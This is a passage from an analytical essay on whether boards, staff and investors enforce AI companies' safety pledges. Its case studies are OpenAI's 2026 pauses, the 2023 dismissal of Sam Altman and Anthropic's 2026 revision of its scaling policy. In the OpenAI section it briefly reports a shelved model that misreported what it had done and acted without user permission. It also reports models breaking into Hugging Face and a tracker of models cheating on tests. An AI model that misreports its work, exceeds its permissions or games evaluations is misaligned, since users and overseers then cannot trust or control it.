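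That defence seems too generous, since the company was already treating the model as ASL-3 in practice. Still, the retreat was modest, and Anthropic did put the new safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment unless the company lists and justifies its changes. Anthropic had documented this change, but a journalist had to bring it to public attention.

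*Obsolete* mentions no objection from a director, trustee or employee. Some employees may have objected privately, or most may have thought the new approach was better.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work on new models. It had suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. Axios noted that four days earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Each company judged its own models against its own standards.

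In late September OpenAI also halted training of its top models on tasks that involved external tools, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, whose interview is relayed in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*. The model wrote better than its predecessor and was better at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety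 concerns*.

Shelving a finished model is expensive, and OpenAI shelved this one the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. The loss was probably limited. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added two other models to its range the week before. By 19 November it had also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists among that month's new models. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the shelved model back, because an assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product.

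It is also unclear which pledge OpenAI was keeping. A model that deceives its users doesn't obviously cross any threshold in the 2025 Preparedness Framework, and the shelving fits Altman's general assurance better than it fits any written rule.

Little is known about who made these decisions. Altman gave the reason for the August pause, Jain gave the reasons for shelving the model, and Reporter.gr attributes the second decision only to the company. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had the power to halt a release, but the press accounts do not report that it did. It may have ordered the halt, advised it, or only heard about it.

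The best evidence that staff pressure influenced OpenAI's August pause is the opinion of Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom. He told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior people had already gone, including Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke. If Altman expected more departures and paused to prevent them, OpenAI's staff enforced the pledge without having to punish anybody. But he also faced growing scrutiny from officials after OpenAI's models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, and he may have believed that the models were unsafe. An auditor would record the same pause in each case.

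### Who gets to see a breach

Companies may be giving outsiders less information for checking their pledges. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score how much AI developers disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers had changed their criteria and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which may explain part of the fall.

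Outsiders can avoid relying on disclosure by testing the models themselves. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. On its test of whether models cheat to get a good score, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, 0.8% of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Homewood and colleagues warn that this kind of tie can compromise a reviewer, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Tests like these also can't show whether a company skipped a check it had promised to run.

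Only somebody with access to the company's records is likely to find that sort of breach, and Homewood and colleagues point out that directors and many employees also lack that access. They suggest giving the board a detailed report of each compliance review, bodies such as Anthropic's trust a similar report, and staff a lightly redacted one. Sending a report to all staff could also help them act together, because each would know that the others had received the same evidence.

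## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Four days later they agreed to take him back, because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. No other board of a leading AI company has removed its chief executive, so this is the best evidence of what happens when insiders use their strongest power. The directors had evidence against Altman that most of the staff had never seen, and did not share it with them.

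### The directors and their complaints

The directors sat on the board of OpenAI's original nonprofit, which governed the whole organisation, including the business that made ChatGPT. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) stressed that the independent directors owned no shares in the company. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

The board had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of CSET. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to remove Altman.

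Much of what we know about the board's reasons comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, later brought against the company. Sutskever gave sworn testimony in October 2025, part of which appears in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of the remaining ones were not obviously friendly with Altman.

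McCauley's testimony, which Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes, gives the fullest list of complaints. Answering a lawyer's questions, she agreed that six things had counted against Altman:

- He had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had said that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He had not told the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review.
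- He had not told them about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had claimed that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He had claimed that OpenAI's lawyers said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's review.

The evidence for these complaints varied in quality. The directors knew firsthand that nobody had warned them about ChatGPT. Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to the trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field. But the material on GPT-4 Turbo came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to the lawyer concerned and did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model.

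Still, people who ended up on different sides described Altman's conduct in similar terms. Murati, who soon wanted him back, testified that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. So the directors probably meant what they said about his honesty, even if some of their examples were weak.

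### The quarrel over Toner's report

In October 2023, Toner co-published the CSET report that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. By Toner's account in Fortune (2024), the report enraged Altman. She said he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. According to the trial live blog by Field and Lopatto, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, but that director denied saying so.

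Like Altman, Sutskever objected to the report, even though he already wanted Altman gone. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish, and at one point he supported removing Toner. A company can reasonably expect its directors not to praise a competitor in public. But these directors served a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits all humanity, and governments needed to know which companies' safety promises to believe.

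Revenge for Altman's attack on Toner does not explain the dismissal well, because Sutskever had had doubts about him for at least a year. But the quarrel may have made the directors act sooner. Four of the six directors opposed Altman. Without Toner, the split would have been three to two, and adding one director friendly to Altman would have produced a tie.

In April 2023, before Toner's place on the board came into question, Altman had told the board that D'Angelo, another of the four, should probably step down because of a conflict of interest. Quora had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner testified that this did not meet the standard the board had agreed on, and she thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse because D'Angelo had become a more active director. If she was right, Altman was trying to remove potential opponents one at a time.

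### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the termination on Thursday 16 November and announced it the next day. Their statement said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no example and did not accuse him of breaking a safety pledge.

The board made Murati interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

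OpenAI's executives then told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible, because the nonprofit's mission was to benefit humanity rather than to preserve a company, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI.

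The directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The proposal quickly failed because of practical obstacles. Sutskever recalled that Toner had supported it most. Marketing AI Institute notes that Toner has publicly denied arranging the call and disputes that the other directors favoured a merger. She testified, however, that a merger was worth considering among a set of difficult options.

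By Sunday night the board had lost the support of Mira Murati, its interim chief executive. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reconstructs the events from trial exhibits. Murati had rehired Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. In another statement, they stood by their decision and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati refused to sign it. She texted Altman at about 2:30 on Monday morning that things were going very badly for him.

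Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. More than 750 of them signed a letter to the directors threatening to resign and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. They said the way the board had dismissed Altman and demoted Brockman had jeopardised their work and undermined the company and its mission. They also complained that the board had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her.

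Murati signed first. By early Monday morning Sutskever had signed too, although he had put his name to Altman's termination on Thursday. He testified that he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

The staff had a lot of money at stake. They expected to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended that sale. While Microsoft was discussing hiring them, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated in a text message that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Divided equally among 750 people, $25 billion is about $33 million each, though actual holdings must have varied widely.

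On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board, as did Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, published with Taylor when the new arrangements took effect, Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. The staff's threat to resign had therefore succeeded without anyone permanently giving up a job.

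Altman had to return without his board seat and accept an outside review. But he got the seat back in March 2024, after the review, and by then three of the four people who had voted to dismiss him had left the board.

### What the outside review settled

For the review, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 says that the old board acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement accurately described its reasons. But it says that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the board acted in haste, without giving him a chance to respond or warning important stakeholders.

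According to the summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This seems to conflict with McCauley's list, half of which concerned safety reviews. Both could be true if the directors objected to what Altman had told them about the reviews, whether or not they thought the models were dangerous. Even so, the summary separates honesty from safety too sharply. Directors who cannot believe what a chief executive says about safety reviews have a safety problem, because they have few other ways to find out whether the reviews took place.

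OpenAI never published the full review, which Taylor and Summers oversaw. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and had known him for a long time. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

Musk's lawsuit did not settle whose account of the dismissal was right. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The witnesses also had interests of their own. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Sutskever put his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of the board's methods helped OpenAI, but he was also criticizing himself, which makes it more believable.

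The directors' statements and later testimony did not accuse Altman of breaking a published pledge, so the case does not clearly test whether a board will enforce one. It most resembles a quiet retreat from a commitment, in which directors discover that they were not told the truth about safety procedures. It does show that directors who held no shares were willing to dismiss the leader of a highly successful AI company over his honesty with them.

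### Would an explanation have saved the dismissal?

On one reading, the directors lost because they were badly prepared. They spent weeks collecting evidence and then gave the staff a single vague sentence of explanation. Toner testified that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, consulted the company's personnel files, or sought input from Microsoft or other investors. Sutskever thought the staff would not feel strongly either way. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

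The worst gap in the directors' preparations was that they had not secured Murati's public support. She had supplied much of the evidence, and they were relying on her to run the company. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out. Murati wanted the board to make the decision legitimate, Toner said, and did not see that her own support could do that.

The other reading is that no explanation would have won over the staff, because they stood to lose too much money and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Murati's behaviour is also the best evidence for this view. She knew more about the complaints than almost anyone, and the directors had explained their reasons to her again on Sunday night, yet she still wanted Altman back. If the full case did not persuade her, a longer public statement might not have persuaded engineers who had never had a problem with him.

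Later events give this reading some further support. Toner described the board's reasons publicly in 2024, and the trial made many of the documents public in 2026, but Altman remained chief executive. This evidence is weak because by then his opponents had lost their board seats, and many people may have considered the matter closed.

Sutskever's case counts against a purely financial explanation. He voted for the dismissal despite holding about $4 billion in vested shares, and he testified that he was not worried about losing them. Murati also gave a reason other than money, saying the process was not transparent and could not be trusted. But an employee worried about money might say the same, so her complaint is weaker evidence than Sutskever's vote.

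The staff's financial stakes could also have led them to support either leader. An employee with valuable shares wants the company to survive, so she will probably stay if she expects her colleagues to stay, even if she preferred Altman. If she expects them to leave, she should take the job at Microsoft, because her shares will soon be worth little. Both outcomes are stable, and large shareholdings make each more so. The outcome depended on what the staff expected each other to do, and events over the weekend shifted those expectations in Altman's favour.

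Nadella may have been following the staff as well. He testified that talk of a new company had alarmed him and that he wanted to keep the people who had built the technology, "one way or the other". If Murati and the senior researchers had announced on Friday that they were staying, keeping those people would have meant continuing to support OpenAI. But Nadella was firmly on Altman's side that weekend, so this explanation is far from certain.

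Poor preparation seems to explain the board's failure better than the money at stake does, though the money left the directors little room for error. They probably needed to convince only a few people whom the rest of the 750 would follow, and to give those few an explanation good enough to repeat.

Preparing the people whose support the board needed would have been difficult, because each additional person who knew about the plan made a leak more likely. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the board's discussions. The officials who overthrew Khrushchev faced the same risk, but they won over the secret police before they acted. OpenAI's directors secured a majority of the board, but the people who could make the decision hold were outside it. The directors could at least have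 drafted a fuller statement without telling anyone else.

### Staff and investors who protect the leader

The staff and Microsoft had no legal power to overrule the board. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors held a majority on the four-person board. They could have refused to resign and let the staff leave, but they would then have controlled a company with almost no employees.

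This shows that having a board, staff and investors who can each act as a check on a chief executive does not necessarily make punishment likelier, because each group can also protect the executive from the others. OpenAI's employees reversed the only sanction the board had imposed by threatening to resign together, a threat that might one day be used to enforce a safety pledge.

The letter is a poor measure of how much the staff trusted Altman. Two of its signatories had compiled the case against him, and some others may have signed because nearly everyone around them was signing. Their conditional threat to leave also carried little risk, since Microsoft had offered to hire them all. A researcher who resigns alone over a broken pledge usually has less protection.

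The formula for the expected audience cost therefore needs a fourth step, in which insiders who have acted together also make the punishment last. In the earlier example, an expected cost of 12 was just enough to make a leader keep a pledge that cost 10. If the staff reversed half of all dismissals, and a reversed dismissal cost the leader nothing, the expected cost would fall to 6 and the leader would break the pledge.

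Directors face a similar calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they value a lasting dismissal at 10 and lose 20 if the leader returns and they lose their seats. If q is the chance that the dismissal lasts, acting is worthwhile only when

10q − 20(1 − q) > 0

which requires q to be more than two-thirds. After watching what happened to Toner and McCauley, other directors may put q lower than they would have before, and chief executives can make the same estimate. However, the next board can also learn from the 2023 board's mistakes, for example by having a successor who will defend the decision in public.

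A published pledge might make that defence easier. The case against Altman depended on private conversations and screenshots, some of which Murati may not have wanted to reveal. If a chief executive releases a model without running a test the company publicly promised, the directors can point to the promise and the missing result. Staff can then judge the evidence without having to trust the board. The 2023 case may therefore understate a board's ability to enforce a clear pledge, though there is no reason to think a pledge would make employees care less about their shares.

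Directors could also use a smaller sanction, such as halting a single release, which OpenAI's safety committee can now do. This would leave the chief executive in place and give staff much less reason to threaten to leave. It would not have resolved the 2023 dispute, which was about whether the directors could trust Altman at all.

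## Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. The promise was probably the best-known safety pledge any AI company had made. Anthropic withdrew it openly and explained why, which gave insiders a good opportunity to respond if they were willing to punish such a retreat. Yet there is no public record of a director, trustee, employee or investor penalizing the company's leaders for it.

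The case was a slightly easier test for Anthropic's leaders than it looks. The company said it did not yet face the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals continued. It had never had to pause under the promise, and nobody could point to a dangerous model it had released because the promise was dropped.

### What the old policy promised

Anthropic's central promise in the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy was to stop scaling up its models, or to "delay the deployment of new models", if it could not comply with the safety procedures those models required (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

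The pledge always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

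So Anthropic had already weakened the pledge considerably sixteen months before removing it. The exception was in a footnote, which may help explain why many people still thought the pledge was firm.

### What replaced it

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will keep protections at least as strong as the ones it already uses to stop people from making chemical and biological weapons with its models. The strictest future measures, including security that could keep state-backed hackers from stealing model weights, became recommendations. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

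Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it considers ambitious but achievable. One is to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Anthropic calls these public goals and "not hard commitments". It will grade its own progress, and says it will try not to lower goals simply because it has missed them.

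Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The reports cover some models that only Anthropic staff use. An outside expert has to review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the published version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the danger. In February, Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

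The remaining promises to delay depend on competitors. The table compares what Anthropic promised in each version to do if its safeguards were not ready. The delays in the last column apply only to highly capable models.

| Situation | 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Pause | Delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| A rival has passed the threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards, if it admits the risk and presses for regulation | No promise to delay |
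| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could loosen if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and tightens them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

The change weakens the position of an insider who wants a delay, who now has to show that the conditions for stopping hold. Under the old policy, a leader who wanted to go ahead had to invoke the exception and defend it.

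The new policy does contain one useful check on the chief executive. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway.

### Who approved it

Dario Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to a TIME report summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic also had to consult the trust, but there is no public account of what the trustees advised.

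Anthropic had begun work on the change more than a year earlier. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, said that many staff had access to early discussion of a similar change in January 2025. Drafts close to the final text had been visible to even more staff for at least three months before publication. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the work, started pushing for the change in February 2025.

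Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the change only "very recently". By then, any director who objected would have been opposing a finished policy that management supported, although directors may have influenced earlier drafts. Daniela Amodei, a director, is married to Karnofsky, but if the vote was unanimous, the change would have passed without her.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an unnamed board member who contrasted the new, more flexible policy with tying the company to the mast. This would be the only known public comment from a director other than Dario Amodei, but Semafor may have misidentified the person it quoted, because Karnofsky, who is not on the board, used almost the same phrase in his defence of the policy that day.

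### The case against a binding pause

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that stopping would not help anyone, because Anthropic would probably lose its relevance as an innovator that understood the most advanced AI while other companies continued. He denied that the company had made a U-turn and said it would do as well as or better than its competitors if all of them dealt openly and properly with catastrophic risk.

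Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He hoped the policies would push companies to work harder on safeguards and give governments something to turn into law. He now thinks that a company that paused alone would look deluded and alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

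Karnofsky also thinks the old pledge worked well when its demands were difficult but possible. It required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules) when users asked about biological and chemical weapons. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and he believes they would not have achieved as much without the policy. Anthropic (2026) makes the same claim in its announcement of the change and says it introduced these safeguards at a reasonable cost.

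The next levels would have been far harder to meet. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed hackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest security level it describes is "currently not possible".

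Anthropic kept the pledge while k, in the formula for the expected audience cost, was modest, and dropped it when k was about to rise sharply. A cynical leader would do the same, but so would a sincere one who had discovered that the promise was much harder to keep than expected. Outsiders cannot tell from the timing which kind of leader they are dealing with.

The strongest argument against binding pledges is that they can discourage companies from being honest about test results. Williams and Freund say the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The evidence often left room for doubt. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't prove that the risk is high.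 It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

A severe penalty for admitting danger weakens insider enforcement because it gives a leader a reason to keep the danger unclear, and directors cannot punish a breach if nobody will say that a model has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic could have kept the penalty and let outside experts decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, though it says no established organisations yet do this kind of review.

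Competition also justifies the change less than Anthropic suggests, because an exception in the old pledge already let the company lower its safeguards when a careless rival was ahead or close behind. As Mowshowitz observes, the 2026 change gave Anthropic the freedom to reach a dangerous threshold first. Karnofsky considered keeping the old pledge until the company needed the exception and conceded that this would not obviously have been wrong. He preferred to change the policy early because he thought its demands were already distorting the company's safety work.

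### What Anthropic's staff had told people

Critics object less to the new text than to how Anthropic's employees had described the old one. The fullest account comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out, and that he should hold Anthropic accountable to it. He says some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the company's models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky, he says, had always described the policy to him more cautiously.

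These conversations were mostly private, and Habryka is a long-standing critic of Anthropic, but one public exchange supports him. In a discussion of the original policy, someone complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the commenter could not have read the policy.

Hubinger said in 2026 that he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions for a pause, not that Anthropic would never change them. This defence fits the literal wording of what he wrote. But a person who asks when a company will pause usually wants to know whether it will, and his answer did not mention that Anthropic might change the conditions first.

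Karnofsky says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalls that Anthropic employees justified working there by first telling him that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities and then, after it did, by pointing to the RSP. But Bloom does not describe a decision of his own that depended on the pledge, and none of the critics Mowshowitz quotes names a recruit who joined because of it.

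Thomas's admission is better evidence because it went against his employer's interest. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people concerned about safety, though he thought the assurances about not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He said that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, including himself, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism.

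It seems fair to say that Anthropic broke a promise, even though it followed its own amendment procedure. It had publicly reserved the right to revise the policy, so a careful reader would have expected changes to the details, but few would have expected it to remove the central commitment, especially after its own staff had vouched for that commitment.

### Mowshowitz's and GovAI's assessments

Mowshowitz similarly thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. He gives the company credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rules. In his view, by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it had mostly been deciding for itself whether its safety arguments were reasonable, so the new text was a more honest description of how the company already worked.

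He is much less generous about the new promises, which he calls statements of intent. He argues that Anthropic should say it is "intending" to do things and stop saying it is committed to them. He expects the company to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead in nearly every case, but he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever accepts a long and costly pause.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought removing the pledge was a smaller loss than it appeared. They judged that admitting the constraint was better than retaining a promise the company would not follow, and they valued the new reports, particularly for what they reveal about models used only inside Anthropic.

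Their remaining objections are practical. Releasing a dangerous model in breach of a pause pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and they do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits the danger and justifies the release. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They suggest that Anthropic could have made less demanding promises without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

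Those suggestions seem easier for insiders to enforce than the old pledge was. A director can check a staffing figure without deciding how dangerous a model is, and a chief executive would struggle to argue that a rival's progress had made the figure impossible to reach.

### How insiders responded

Most employees who spoke publicly defended the change, some with regret. Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original policy, although he considered the new one an improvement. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026, and called this sad. He thought the new commitments still had some weight. Hubinger said the original policy had depended on governments turning such promises into regulation, which he now thought very unlikely.

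There is no public record of an employee resigning in protest at version 3.0 after Anthropic published it. The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma had resigned earlier that month. Staff had been able to read drafts for months, so anyone who left over the change might have done so before it became public.

Less is known about investors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thought it plausible that Anthropic had used the pledge to attract investors who cared about safety, but could not confirm it. Thomas declined to discuss fundraising, except to say that one early round came well before the policy existed. No investor is on record as withholding money over the change.

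On 2 April Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even when none of the conditions about competitors applied, and described the revision as mostly a clarification. The new sentence adds very little for insiders to enforce, since a leader can say that she considered a pause and rejected it. Later that month Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and the right to regular briefings. Trustees who disliked the February change may have asked for these powers, or Anthropic may have already planned them. In either case, the company's leaders gave up a little control but did not restore the pledge.

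### Why the penalty was so light

Insiders certainly noticed the retreat. Either they did not object to it, or they objected and did not act.

The directors had the power to stop the change and apparently all voted for it, so they probably let it through because they agreed with it. Whether the staff agreed is harder to judge, because few employees commented publicly and those who did were probably unrepresentative. Karnofsky acknowledged that staff had debated whether the new goals would be as powerful without the threat of a delay, so not all of them were enthusiastic.

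People can agree with a new policy and still punish a company for breaking its promise. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company accountable for making the promise and breaking it. His reaction is very close to a pure audience cost, because he objects to the broken promise and not to the policy change. But he is an outsider and can do little except criticise. Among the employees, Thomas came closest to this position, and he also did no more than criticise.

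A lack of power might explain the staff's silence, though it cannot explain the directors' inaction. Employees had no vote on the change, and their anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy did not cover an amendment that the board had properly approved. They could still have resigned together or signed an open letter, and many could easily have found other jobs. If a large group had objected but felt powerless, some sign of a failed protest, such as a petition or a leaked memo, would probably have reached the public, but none has. That is only weak evidence against this explanation, because people who expect a protest to fail often don't start one.

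The third possibility is that insiders accepted Anthropic's excuses. One was that the company had always said it could revise the policy, and it had followed the stated procedure for doing so. This did not persuade critics such as Habryka, who replied that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. Directors may have found this excuse more persuasive because they were part of the procedure.

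The excuse about rivals was more effective. Williams and Freund largely accepted it after studying the policy, which suggests that it can persuade careful outsiders as well as employees who own shares. Bowman and Thomas also supported the change in large part because, by 2026, neither governments nor competitors had done what Anthropic had hoped. Their reasoning fits the survey experiments in which a president lost less support for backing down if he said new information had justified it.

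The excuse seems to have been part of why these employees agreed. If Anthropic had said only that the pledge was too expensive, some might have reacted very differently. The same may be true of the directors, but little is known about their reasons for the vote.

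## Staff who resign

An employee who objects to a broken safety pledge can resign without winning a vote or persuading colleagues, but making the company's leader lose something as a result is harder.

### What a departure costs a leader

When employees resign, the most direct loss to the company is their skill. It may need months to replace someone who knows how to train or test its best models, and that person may take the knowledge to a rival. The loss is larger when the person runs a team, because others may follow. The company loses almost nothing if it was already planning to close the team.

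Resignations can also put off recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he puts pressure on Anthropic's rivals by asking candidates who join because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and the story supports his case that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a safety practice just to fit in at Anthropic, and that rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

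Resignations could make a rival more careful even if it overestimates how much they hurt recruiting. But this pressure works only if candidates can choose a company with a better record. If every leading company has dropped the same pledge, a candidate who cares about it can only stay out of the industry.

Staff who resign can also reveal what they know. They can no longer be fired for criticising the company, and they may be the first to tell directors or journalists about a breach that only staff could see. Outsiders have more reason to believe someone who gave up a lot of money to leave, because giving it up suggests sincerity, though a sincere critic can still be wrong.

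### Who leaves first

Resignations over a broken pledge can make it easier for a company to back away from the next one. The people who leave are usually those who cared most about the pledge, so the remaining staff are less likely to object. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described how the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of the critics who would have pushed hardest for improvement.

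Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 50 researchers testing its models, and ten of them would refuse to work on a release that broke a pledge. Ten refusals would delay the release by a month, but four would delay it by only a few days. If six of the ten resign over one broken pledge, and the company replaces them with people who would work on such a release, only four are left to refuse next time. The resignations do more damage to the company's leader the first time, but they make the next pledge easier to break.

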